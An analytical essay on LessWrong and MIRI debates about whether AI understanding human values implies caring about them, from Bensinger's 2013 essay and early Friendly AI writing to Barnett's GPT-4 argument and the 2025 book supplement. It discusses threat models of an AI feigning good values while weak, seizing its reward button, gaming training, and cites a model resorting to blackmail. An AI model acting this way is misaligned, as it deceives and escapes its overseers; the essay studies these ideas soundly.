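The title is ambiguous because a genie receives a spoken wish, while an AI also has the goal in its code. A reader could easily picture an AI that accepts an instruction, understands it and decides to do something else. Years later, a LessWrong commenter in an argument about whether the essay applied to language models wrote that if the essay was not about disobedience, "the title was pretty misleading".

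Bensinger's text supports a different reading. The AI does not care what you "Really Meant", and his example is a superintelligence that knows its programmers would be horrified but keeps making paperclips. It follows the utility function they gave it exactly, and a spoken command affects what it does only if that function gives it a reason to listen. The AI may well ignore someone who shouts at it to stop, because its programmers never successfully made stopping part of its goal.

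A contributor to the later discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* read Yudkowsky's view of the dopamine drip in the same way. On this reading, the AI would understand people's protests and continue because nobody had programmed it to want what those people wanted.

Bensinger posted on his own blog on the same day as the essay, under the title "The seed is not the superintelligence". That title describes his argument better than the essay's title does. He told a critic in the LessWrong discussion that "the seed is not the superintelligence" was one of the essay's two main theses.

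### "Tell the AI in English"

Bensinger's essay drew nearly 500 comments, and not everyone who defended it was describing the same kind of AI as he was. One commenter argued against Loosemore's side that an AI told to "make humans happy" would choose the drip because nobody had told it to "give humans what they actually want". That AI gets its goal by reading an English sentence too literally, which is the kind of machine Loosemore found absurd. Bensinger's AI understands the sentence correctly, but its goal comes from its code.

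The same commenter then imagined a better version that has read everything people have written about happiness and is told to give them what they actually want. The commenter's answer to what this version would do was "who knows?" That conclusion is more modest than Bensinger's, and probably more defensible, since nobody has described the machine's design.

Phil Goetz, a regular LessWrong contributor, thought the real choice was between writing a goal as a formal specification and telling the AI in English. He argued that a single false statement can collapse a formal system, whereas an AI that interprets ordinary language should tolerate mistakes. He expected the worst result of the English approach to be more like "With Folded Hands", Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Goetz attributed this approach to Loosemore, who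 replied that he was "not at all saying that" and had only been dissecting other people's claims about AI.

Bensinger answered that Goetz was describing route A, which is route B with an extra stage at the beginning. The AI would still have to turn the English into some internal representation, and Bensinger could not see why the extra stage should make route A safer. This answer does not refute Goetz's point about brittleness, because two representations of the same goal can differ in how badly a small error damages them. But Goetz had not shown that an AI would build the less brittle one just because its instructions were in English.

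Another commenter objected to Goetz, on more technical grounds, that an AI told what to do in English would try to maximise something like "my current opinion of what this sentence means". It could then raise its score by changing how it interprets English, so that "make everyone happy" meant "set the score to the largest number the computer can store". Someone replied that, by the same logic, an AI that wanted paperclips would tamper with its paperclip counter. An AI that really has a goal judges such a change by its current goal, which the change does nothing to achieve.

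Like Bensinger's argument about the seed, the reply relies on an AI preserving its goal as it improves, whether that goal is a bad one or the goal of doing what people mean. Bensinger could accept this, since he had said that an AI with the goal of doing what people mean would be Friendly. He thought the difficulty was giving the AI that goal at the start.

### Whether language has to come first

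The essay's most thorough critic, commenting as Juno_Watt, proposed a "Loosemore architecture", in which the AI has only two goals, to understand English and to obey the directive to be friendly to humans. It would learn the details of friendliness by pursuing the first goal, and programmers could test its understanding along the way. Juno_Watt answered each of Bensinger's objections about the difficulty of language by saying that someone has to solve the problem anyway. In Juno_Watt's view, a machine would not count as a general AI if it could not pass a Turing test, which requires conversing well enough for a judge to take it for a person.

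Bensinger disagreed. He said an alien species as intelligent as ours would probably fail to pass as human, and we would fail to pass as them, but nobody would conclude that either species lacked general intelligence. A superintelligence could pass the test if it wanted to, but programmers did not have to solve that problem, because it was one the superintelligence could "solve for itself". He also thought that a machine could pass the test without a deep understanding of human morality.

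He was right that a definition can't tell us which ability will arrive first. But Juno_Watt also argued, on practical grounds, that an AI you can't talk to would be of limited use and less safe, since you couldn't tell it to stop or explain what you disliked. This is a reason to expect developers to work on language early, whether or not general intelligence requires it. Bensinger replied that people can give a machine instructions even if it can't pass for human. That is true, but it leaves open how much the machine would need to understand before anyone wanted to use it.

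Despite the tone of their exchange, Bensinger and Juno_Watt both thought that understanding was not enough and that someone had to program the AI to care. Bensinger had written that the AI will not act on its programmers' true intentions unless they work out how to make it value those intentions. Juno_Watt replied that they would have to work it out, then, and that this was "hardly a fatal objection". Juno_Watt took solving Friendliness to mean loading a detailed account of friendliness in advance, and thought that making the AI care would be much easier. Bensinger counted any code that reliably made the AI care as a solution to Friendliness, so his claim that there was no shortcut was partly a matter of definition. Neither showed how hard the code would be to write.

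Loosemore also joined in, saying he had posted a detailed critique while Bensinger was defending the essay on his own blog. He complained that LessWrong readers were downvoting his comments so fast that they disappeared from view. He said his conversation with Bensinger on LessWrong had been productive but ended after Yudkowsky insulted him.

### Designs that work while the AI is weak

Other objections concerned testing. One commenter suggested keeping the AI in a secure box and asking it how to build a Friendly AI. Someone answered that an AI you could trust with this question would already be Friendly. The reply was that you need not trust the answer if you can check it yourself. This partly answers Bensinger's seventh objection, since people can often verify a solution they could not have found. But checking works only if people can recognise a correct design, and if reading a wrong one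 does not lead them to do what the AI wants.

A different commenter argued that a superintelligence which misread "make humans happy" could never have got that far. Long before giving an AI such an instruction, people would have asked it to knit a sweater. If it knitted a tiny one to save yarn, they would have punished or scrapped it. An AI that survived years of this would have learned to ask what people meant by a vague request, and to show them the plans before building a house.

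The answer was that an AI trained this way would learn to avoid whatever made people type "Bad AI!" While it was weak, it could do this only by asking for clarification, but once it was powerful, it could stop them from typing. The person who gave this answer compared the AI with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. Such an agent would be helpful throughout training, then take control of its reward button as soon as it safely could.

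The top comment on the essay extends this into three stages. The commenter worried about how many flawed designs seem to work while the AI is in "subhuman mode". At first, pressing a reward button when the AI behaves morally appears to make it moral. As the AI approaches human ability, it gains a reason to tell its programmers that their theory was right and that the button had given it good values. Once it is superintelligent, it turns all the matter it can reach into circuitry for the reward button. In 2003, Yudkowsky had similarly told Hibbard that an AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to win.

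The remark gives a reason, missing from the essay, why programmers might not notice a wrong goal in time to correct it. It also requires the AI to understand a good deal before it becomes superintelligent, because the AI can't hide its real goal without knowing what its programmers hoped to see and what would alarm them. This is compatible with Bensinger's doubt that a seed would understand its first instructions, since the remark is about a later stage, when the AI is close to human ability. But the remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in this discussion expected AI to understand people only after it was too late.

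The commenter with the sweater example had a good reply. An AI trained on rewards might come to think of its reward as doing what people want, and that idea would become central to how it reasons. When it later considered pressing the button itself, it would judge the option by that idea and reject it, much as many people reject the dopamine drip.

Two others worked through a simpler case, in which a trainer presses a button to reward a machine when its robotic arm writes prime numbers on a blackboard. One of them distinguished the learning process from the model it produces. The model predicts reward by checking whether new primes are on the board, and the machine chooses actions that score well on this check. Pressing the button puts no primes on the board, so the machine has no reason to press it. If it could foresee that pressing the button would change its model, it might even write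 a message asking people not to force its arm onto the button.

The other replied that the machine would keep learning. If the trainer began rewarding square numbers instead, the machine would learn to write squares, so if it ever discovered that pressing the button brings reward, it would learn to press the button. Which of them was right depends on whether the machine tries the button before it understands enough to avoid it. Bensinger's essay could not settle this, because it assumes that programmers have written the machine's utility function, and in this case nobody has.

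## The charge made after language models: stating our values was said to be hard

In his 2013 essay, Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to write an AI's goal themselves, and thought it would be extremely hard to write one that picked out what people want. In his October 2023 LessWrong post, Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this job look much easier than MIRI had led people to expect, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should become more optimistic as a result. All three replied under the post, and in much of the long thread people tell one another that they have misread something.

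### Barnett's argument

Barnett starts by agreeing with MIRI that nobody there thought an AI would fail to understand human values. He writes that MIRI had always said getting an AI to care about those values was a further difficulty. He calls the opposite reading of MIRI a straw man, and he later put a notice at the top of the post asking readers not to draw that conclusion from it.

An assistant can fail to do what you intended because your instructions didn't capture your intention, which is the problem of specification, or because they did and the assistant doesn't want to follow them. Barnett says MIRI expected both problems to be hard with AI. He quotes papers and talks from 2016 and 2017 that treat specification as a serious obstacle. According to him, the main reason they gave was complexity of value, the thesis that nobody can compress what people want into a short rule.

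Barnett's evidence is GPT-4, which gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what a person meant rather than what they literally typed. He concludes that it is probably on the way to an adequate solution to specification, where "adequate" means about as good as a human. He expects that programmers will soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it is good or bad, and use the answer as their function for human values. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do.

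He claims only that MIRI described two hard problems and that one of them now looks easier. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone has solved the problem of making an AI care. He also denies that people at MIRI can fairly say they only ever thought the hard part was making an AI care. He cites Bensinger's own essay for this, and he reads it correctly, since the genie in it cares very much about the function its programmers gave it.

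### Knowing our values and reporting them on request

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between an AI that knows what people value and one that can also answer questions about it. In the hospital example, the machine with the badly written pain rule could predict the nurses' reaction, but the programmers had no way to extract that prediction and use it in the rule. With a model like GPT-4, they can describe the silent ward, get the answer that it is dreadful, and use such answers to score the machine's work. They would then have the rating program from the last version of the example, and the remaining danger would be that the machine learns to pursue quiet anyway.

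Barnett added the clearest statement of this difference later, so it was not in the version of the post that the MIRI people answered. The added paragraph says that an AI which merely understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, and Barnett confirmed the addition when a commenter called TekhneMakre brought up edits. The earlier version already said that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones "visibly to us", rather than only knowing right from wrong in a way people can't access. An attentive reader could have found the distinction there, though TekhneMakre admitted glazing over it.

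Reporting partly overlaps with motivation, because a model that gives its honest judgement when asked is already doing something its makers want. Another commenter, Lauro Langosco, read Barnett as saying that MIRI thought AI would not both understand human values and be honest about them. Langosco had never seen MIRI claim this. Barnett answered that MIRI need not have made that exact claim, since it had said that specification would be hard. Barnett has the stronger argument here, because someone who says a job is hard is wrong if it turns out to be easy, even if it becomes easy in a way nobody had considered. But a weak model's honesty does not guarantee that a much stronger model will be honest, and MIRI was worried about the stronger one.

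Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Barnett for an actual design. He asked whether the plan was to have a language model rate outcomes and then use its ratings as the reward for training a second AI that acts in the world. He also asked whether the plan assumed that someone had solved "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue the goal its trainers were rewarding. Barnett said that this was basically the plan and gave it a better than even chance of working. Kokotajlo thought inner alignment, which the plan assumed was solved, sounded like the whole problem.

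Barnett also said that getting good outcomes from AI beyond human level would take more than this, because a human-quality specification might produce "weird bugs" when an AI optimises it to the extreme. This exception is large, because the galaxy of smiley faces and the people in jars are both stories about an AI taking a roughly right goal to an extreme.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict something as simple as whether a person will give a thumbs-up. Anyone whose close reading of his old essays showed otherwise, he said, had reached a contradiction and should start over. This half of his reply answers the cruder charge, which Barnett had not made. Barnett responded by quoting the passage in which he had called it a straw man.

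Yudkowsky's advice about close reading is also too demanding. What he remembers believing is evidence of what he believed, but a text can convey something its author did not have in mind. He partly admitted this when he said that he and his colleagues had worked out their explanations before anyone expected GPT-4, so they had not taken care to stress at every point that a superintelligence would easily predict what people say.

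Yudkowsky also said that his point about the complexity of wishes concerned the difficulty of getting a wish's content into an AI's preferences, though readers had taken it to show directly that an AI would struggle to work out what was wished for. He argued that the method for instilling preferences is unreliable to begin with, and that complexity increases how much it has to get right. If an AI's preferences had to agree with ours on a single yes-or-no question, a method no better than chance would succeed half the time. If they had to agree on twenty independent questions, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. An AI's ability to recite all twenty correct answers doesn't improve those odds unless something connects its knowledge of the answers to its preferences.

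He compared progress in prediction with making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, but better bearings are no reason to expect one soon. Perpetual motion is impossible, and nobody in the thread argued that making an AI care is impossible, so the comparison assumes what Barnett's critics needed to show.

Several people doubted that predicting and preferring were so sharply distinct in GPT-4. One asked how anyone could know that it only predicts what people want and does not, in some sense, want to complete the tasks it is given. Vojta Kovařík, who strongly endorsed what he took to be MIRI's position, accepted that current language models do care about our preferences. In his view, the problem had always been getting powerful AIs to care robustly, so that they keep caring under much heavier optimisation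 and don't also care about something else. His claim is more careful than "it understands but doesn't care", and harder to test on a weak model.

### Phoning a friend

One participant tried to restate the argument in a form both sides could accept. In this summary, Yudkowsky was arguing that human values are complex, so an AI won't come to care about them by luck, while Barnett was arguing that programmers can now refer to those values very briefly, with a line of code that asks GPT what's good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

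Bensinger replied that a program can equally well "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good". That instruction is also short, and nobody thinks it solves any part of the alignment problem. Phoning a moral philosopher, or Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, wouldn't help either. Before counting GPT-4 as very good news, Bensinger wanted a specific way of using it that phoning someone doesn't offer.

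Others thought the comparison was bad because a person on the phone is slower and less intelligent than a superintelligence and is missing most of the context. A language model built into the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happened.

Bensinger is right that a short reference to our values does not make an AI act on them. In his comparison, the caller's motives are the same after the phone call as before it. The comparison is much weaker against the design Barnett described to Kokotajlo, because programmers can't phone someone about each of ten million training examples, but they can ask a model. Bensinger raised this benefit himself when he asked whether Barnett had in mind getting enormous numbers of new moral judgements without hiring thousands of people to make them. Barnett answered that he wasn't arguing that human-level moral reasoning would help with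 alignment, although it might, but only that specification looked easier than MIRI had suggested. This protected his historical claim, but it didn't use his best answer to Bensinger.

Another commenter gave a more technical reason for doubting that better understanding helps. Training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the training data, and how simple a goal is depends on what the AI already knows. Suppose that in an ignorant AI it takes 1,020 bits to encode the goal of serving human values and 1,000 bits to encode some wrong goal that fits the data equally well. In an AI that knows a lot about people, both figures might fall by 980 bits, to 40 and 20. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the wrong goal is favoured by about a million to one in both cases, because the difference is still 20 bits.

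The commenter did not claim to know the real figures, and thought one rival goal, simply predicting text, might also be easy to encode. The commenter granted that the model has a good concept of human values and explained why that might not matter, which directly challenges Barnett's optimism but does not address his historical claim.

### Whether training can correct preferences

One person in the thread asked why giving an AI our values should be harder than getting it to find them, given that it can find them when we ask. Bensinger replied that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. He argued that an AI that reasons too badly to learn psychology from the evidence will probably do badly at biochemistry and economics too, and that training it to be capable will tend to fix the fault. But an AI that cares less about people can predict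 the motion of the planets just as well. He agreed that complexity alone was not the difficulty, since the world will correct even a complex belief, but said that someone has to give an AI the right complex preferences deliberately.

The commenter 1a3orn objected that this depends on how people train the AI. If half the examples in training and testing are about doing the right thing, training penalizes bad preferences as much as false beliefs. Training can also correct increasingly subtle mistakes. For example, an AI that has learnt not to lie, but hasn't learnt that it may lie to Nazis, will get some examples wrong and be corrected.

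Bensinger answered with the example of an AI being trained to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. It might end up wanting to calculate digits of pi instead, and believe that making diamonds for now would let it calculate more of them later. It would then behave exactly like an AI that wants diamonds, so training would not select against it.

Both have a point, and the hospital example shows where each applies. If the machine has learned to pursue quiet, its trainers can include wards that are quiet because someone has drugged the patients, and score them badly. Training then corrects the preference, as 1a3orn said, but only when the wrong preference leads to behaviour that the trainers see and mark down. A machine that goes along with the trainers for its own reasons never produces that behaviour. To go along with them, it must already understand what they are looking for, so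 Bensinger's example relies on the good understanding that Barnett pointed to.

### How good the function has to be

Some readers agreed that GPT-4 was pretty good at judging outcomes but denied that this was nearly good enough. One of them pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work towards what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If that is what MIRI meant by specifying human values, a model that answers like an ordinary person is still far from doing so.

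Barnett replied that MIRI's own examples set a lower standard. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", somebody wants their mother out of a burning building, unhurt. In a talk by Soares, Mickey Mouse wants a broom to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. In both cases, anybody could say which outcomes are acceptable. Barnett asked whether MIRI really thought that a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike powers would destroy the world while meaning well. He also distinguished an AI that carries out limited tasks from one that takes charge of the future, and said that MIRI had considered specification hard for the limited kind too.

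Bensinger rejected the higher standard in the same thread, so his view doesn't support defending MIRI on the grounds that it always demanded better than human morality. He guessed that making a superintelligence accept correction takes far less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, which in turn takes far less than making it carry out coherent extrapolated volition. He would have been content with an AI that built the equipment for scanning human brains into computers and then shut itself down. But he thought that even this took a great deal of information, and that training an AI to be highly competent works against training it to accept correction.

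Another objection was that GPT-4's answers reflect what its raters approve of, because people trained it partly by rating its replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this point in a draft he posted in the thread, and another commenter concluded that the supposed function for human values is only a stand-in for them. A hospital that used such a model to rate its wards might end up with wards that sound excellent in a written description. If the objection is correct, GPT-4 has not solved specification even in Barnett's modest sense. Barnett could still reply that GPT-4 is a far better stand-in than the pain rule.

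### Whether MIRI ever wanted such a function

Bensinger answered the historical claim most directly after Barnett explained it again. He said he now saw how Barnett's claim differed from saying that AI had become good at language. But he did not think MIRI had ever considered a readable function for human values an important part of the alignment problem, or expected one to solve much of it. Barnett responded with an entry from the reference site Arbital that he assumed Yudkowsky had written. The entry describes a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true values, with the comment that this "probably solves the whole problem".

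They also disagreed about the cauldron example. A commenter called dsj recalled MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do simple everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. Bensinger, who had worked on the main texts that used the example, said it had the narrower purpose of exposing a gap in the theory of rational agents. "Fill a bucket of water" seems a simple task, he argued, yet it is bizarrely difficult to write a short formal description of an optimiser that does this without serious side effects. He said it had never occurred to anyone at MIRI to ask when a neural network would manage to fill a bucket, and that he would now choose a different example because the cauldron had caused so much confusion.

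This answers Barnett, because a working language model doesn't fill a gap in a theory. But it also supports part of his charge, because Bensinger says people did not know how to write the task down. That is a difficulty in stating goals, and it would exist even if the AI were perfectly willing to pursue whatever goal it was given.

Soares took longer to understand Barnett's claim. He had written elsewhere that he remembered people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what "value" meant, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". In a comment on Barnett's post, he said he only partly understood why GPT-4's ability to answer ethical questions mattered, unless Barnett thought MIRI had once called that hard. Barnett assumed that ordinary people can identify what is worth optimising for, and claimed that GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that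 people can do this directly in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser, but accepted that careful enough people could do it indirectly.

When Barnett asked Soares for a task that language models would fail, Soares proposed training one only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected that it would not come up with coherent extrapolated volition or a similar scheme. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only indirectly. It would show whether a model can do original philosophy, whereas Barnett had claimed that it can report ordinary human judgements.

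### The charge about timing

The commenter gallabytes, who told Yudkowsky that the whole dispute was about what comes before superintelligence, made a different charge from Barnett's. Gallabytes wrote that Yudkowsky had "very clearly" thought a major part of the problem was that AIs would not understand human concepts and preferences until they were superintelligent, or very nearly so. Yudkowsky can't rebut this charge by pointing out that he always expected superintelligences to understand people, because the charge is about what AIs understand before then.

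Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in general scientific ability, and said this had changed some of their views about AI. But he was fairly sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master a lot of language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have said that this solved a major part of the problem. Barnett offered an old comment of Yudkowsky's about how hard English is as "some support" for gallabytes. This baffled Bensinger, who said that expecting progress in language to come late is not the same as thinking that such progress is most of what alignment needs.

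He is right about that, but he gave timing more importance in his own 2013 essay than he allowed here. One reason he gave then for not simply telling a seed AI to do what we mean was that it might not be sophisticated enough to understand the instruction. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that understands ordinary English while it is still weak. His argument that the AI must also be made to follow the instruction still applies.

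Barnett had guessed in a footnote that MIRI thought goals were so hard to specify partly because of timing. If MIRI expected AI to understand language only just before it became dangerous, nobody could have used that understanding to state the AI's goals. Another participant said that in the older picture, people build an AI from parts that contain no concepts of human values, and the AI learns those values too late for its builders to refer to them. In the newer picture, the parts already contain the concepts, so builders can try to point at them. The participant added that this is still hard because people can't yet read or steer these systems well.

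Bensinger asked gallabytes for concrete ways good language skills would help. One suggestion was to make an AI think in written sentences that people could read. Bensinger replied that MIRI had shown interest in this kind of research with its Visible Thoughts Project, but he did not think it was a breakthrough on the problem. Someone on his side of the argument said language models were a small piece of good news because their thinking might be readable in this way, but that the success of deep learning was a much larger piece of bad news because its workings are so opaque. The same person said that the things you would want an AI to value, such as accepting correction, are not part of everyday life and so are not in the training text. Someone else objected that they are in the text, because people write about them.

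LessWrong users were still arguing about this after Google released Gemini 3. One had written that, contrary to Bostrom's 2014 book, AIs would probably understand what we mean by our goals before they were superintelligent. Others objected that Bostrom had said the AI may well understand what we mean, and one of them pasted in Gemini output supporting this. Their objection holds only if Bostrom was writing about an AI that was not yet superintelligent.

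### From Barnett's later posts to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

A year after the post, Barnett stood by its content but regretted its wording. He said he had been careless and that people had misread him in a predictable way. His main point, he said, was that developers now had an explicit, easily obtained representation of human values that they could use in training, not that those values were simpler than Yudkowsky thought.

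In another post, Barnett described a conversation he kept having. He would say that language models do what people intend, and someone would reply that MIRI never doubted that AI would understand. He complained that his claim was about behaviour, not understanding. One respondent gave a better answer, saying that these writers had always expected AI to behave well while it was too weak to seize power. Barnett said this would be a good rebuttal only if present models were pretending. The respondent disagreed, arguing that a model might sincerely be trying to help but have slightly wrong goals, and that the error might show only once the model was far more capable.

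The two then agreed on a fair amount, including that it was good news that AI had acquired general knowledge before it could pursue long-term goals independently. Barnett predicted that models trained with ten to a thousand times more computing power would pursue goals much better than current models and accept correction about as readily. The respondent thought that present methods would probably fail on such models, and still put the chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent.

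In January 2025 a LessWrong user asked whether language models had at least partly solved the problem in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", since they can explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without suggesting anything monstrous. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said they had not. He argued that if answering questions about our wishes were enough, a human would do just as well, but people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be a safe target. He accepted that a model avoids the hidden complexity as long as people use it to solve problems the way humans do. But he thought this protection might disappear if developers trained the model heavily to find its own solutions, or joined many copies into something like a large organisation. One part might then put out the fire by collapsing the house, not knowing that the grandmother was inside.

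Wentworth's reply is one of the more useful ones because he accepts Barnett's observation and says where he expects it to stop being true. But his example is an odd choice for his side, because the part of the system that kills the grandmother lacks a piece of information and doesn't seem to lack concern for her.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI assembled a large online supplement to it. In the supplement, MIRI assumes that AIs know about human values. MIRI writes in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the idea of "free people getting what they want" turns up regularly in the text that AIs learn from. But it calls caring about people in the right way "a narrow target", and it doesn't expect an AI to adopt preferences just because its training text mentions them. Yudkowsky had likewise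 told Barnett in 2023 that complexity makes the target in the AI's preferences small.

The supplement also includes MIRI's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, which argues that models are helpful to most users most of the time, but that an AI with strange motives would be too, so one has to look at unusual cases. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and writing worms. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* adds xAI's Grok, which xAI meant to be "truth-seeking" and which Elon Musk admitted was "too eager to please". None of these is obviously a case of a model failing to grasp what its makers wanted. They are evidence against Barnett's claim that models reliably do what people intend, but hardly any evidence against his claim that models can say what people value.

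On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why chatbots that seem to be trying to help shouldn't give us hope. Soares answered with the book's comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but learning this doesn't change what anyone wants. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* notes that even wanting children is not quite the same as caring about genetic fitness.

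A LessWrong commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with evolution, related to Barnett's point about timing. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness while evolution was shaping them, so evolution could not have attached their desires to it. Language models learn about human values before developers shape their behaviour. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to the book by someone about to join Anthropic, similarly argues that early training on so much human writing plausibly gives AIs fairly human-like concepts. Training could then attach a model's motives to the right concept, though Bensinger and 1a3orn had been arguing about whether it does.

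The blogger dynomight agrees that current AI already understands our values fairly well, and thinks it would be hard to stop an AI from learning them. Dynomight distinguishes this from an AI wanting the same things we do. But superintelligence, dynomight adds, may change the world so much that an AI faces situations unlike anything in its training, and it might then no longer know what we want.

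## Friendly AI writing, 2001–2012: do its stories show a machine that misunderstands?

The dispute over GPT-4 was largely about what a few people at MIRI had written years earlier. Few of their stories from 2001 to 2012 are about a machine that tries to do what someone meant and gets it wrong. The earliest texts describe an ideal AI that works out what people mean. Later ones mostly describe devices that follow an exact rule, and the best known of these has no mind at all. Many readers still concluded that the danger was misunderstanding, and some passages gave them good reason to.

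### An AI that learns what its programmers intended

In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first circulated version of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001, about two months before the version 1.0 that people now quote. He listed "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals" among the document's contents. A supergoal is something the AI pursues for its own sake, and "Bayesian" means that the AI treats what programmers say about that goal as evidence. If the hospital's programmers told such an AI to keep patients comfortable, and the next day told it not to sedate everyone, it would treat both statements as evidence of what they had in mind and would expect to have missed something.

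Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* is about how to design goal systems and doesn't cover how to build the intelligence itself. Yudkowsky was therefore asking more about what an AI should do with its understanding of people than about how it would gain that understanding.

In the opening pages, Yudkowsky imagined a perfect Friendly AI, which would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He added that a real one, too, "should be sensitive to programmers' intent", including their intentions about "which intentions are important". He didn't think programmers should have to tell it what to do in every situation. He wrote that managing without such instructions was "a requirement of intelligence in general, almost by definition".

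His example is an imaginary planet where the side of the road people drive on is a violent political issue. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. Although the two parties' politicians would give conflicting instructions, an AI running the traffic could act on their shared aim by finding out which side is safer and directing the cars there.

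Yudkowsky clearly accepted here that an AI would eventually understand human intent. He ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such measures might work for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". But he wrote that his short summary of Friendliness, which included ending involuntary pain, death and coercion, was meant "to make sense to my fellow humans, not to a proto-AI". This is evidence that he doubted a young AI would understand, though he mentions it in passing and doesn't present it as the main danger.

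He was also suspicious of stories about loopholes. He called them the Devil's Contract problem, after the bargain in which the devil honours the wording but still cheats you, and he promised to argue later in the document that such scenarios are "mostly anthropomorphic". This warning in the founding document of Friendly AI writing is evidence against the view that such writing began with literal-minded genies.

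A reader who started with this document would probably conclude that an AI can learn what its programmers intended. But Yudkowsky wrote "should be sensitive" as an instruction to designers, not as a forecast that AI would turn out this way by itself.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) updated the part of Friendly AI theory about what the AI should aim at. He proposed that the AI predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. He wanted it to repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and find the wishes that converge.

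Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision, but says that Fred's volition is to have box B. If Fred asks you for box A and you know the diamond is in box B, you don't help him by giving him box A.

Someone who gives Fred box A may understand his request perfectly well, but makes the mistake of considering only the request. To avoid this mistake for all of humanity, an AI would need to know far more about people than it takes to follow an instruction. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore assumes that a superintelligence would eventually be very good at working out what people want.

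The proposal requires programmers to specify a procedure, which is a smaller job than listing everything people value. But they must build it in from the beginning, when the seed AI may be unable to carry it out. The seed must therefore contain a correct reference to something it may not yet be able to calculate. If the programmers define "knew more" or "converge" badly, the mature AI will apply the bad definition with great skill.

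In a mailing-list post about the proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that the collective volition would be the same function that makes decisions about the AI's own code, not "an external thing" that a separate AI tries to satisfy. In that design, the AI's prediction of what people would want also determines its actions, so it could not know what they want and ignore it. Programmers would get an AI that understands people without caring if they built the prediction but failed to connect it to the decisions.

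### The Outcome Pump

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky asks you to imagine that you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. You have an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome happens. It has no mind and does not accept instructions in English. You use a photograph to pick your mother out on its scanners, then set it to be less likely to reset time the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air.

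The pump's calculation includes nothing that represents what you wanted for your mother. It multiplies the chance of each outcome by one minus that outcome's reset probability, then scales the results so that they add up to one. In Yudkowsky's example of a coin, a reset probability of 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

Yudkowsky imagines wishing for your mother to be rescued from a burning building, then adding exclusions to rule out bad outcomes. If you forbid explosions, she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You would also have to rule out a rescue worker bringing out her body after the fire is over. He then asks what you would give up to save her, such as the family dog or a convicted murderer's life, and whether you would mind if a giant purple monster rescued her but left her traumatised. He concludes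 that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that the only safe genie is one that "shares all your judgment criteria".

Yudkowsky blames the accident on your specification and not on the pump, writing that you "failed to ask for what you really wanted". The accident is like the one in the hospital, where the programmers told the machine to minimise reported pain and it sedated everyone. Yudkowsky makes no claim in the post about how well a weak AI would understand people. The post is also a poor source for the slogan that an AI would know and not care, since he told a commenter in 2024 that it was not about that distinction, which he had tried to cover elsewhere.

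The images make the pump seem more sinister than a device that only changes probabilities. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically makes it extremely unlikely that you will press it, whether because you are happy or because you are dead. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes you, as though an enemy had seen you move. Yudkowsky also surrounds the pump with talk of genies, and he opens with a wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, which drafted wishes to withstand a hostile genie.

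In the comments, one of the post's defenders first took it to be about something actively trying to subvert the wish. Another commenter pointed out that the pump only reruns events, and the defender reread the post and agreed. If someone defending the post could misremember the pump as malicious, new readers are likely to see it that way too.

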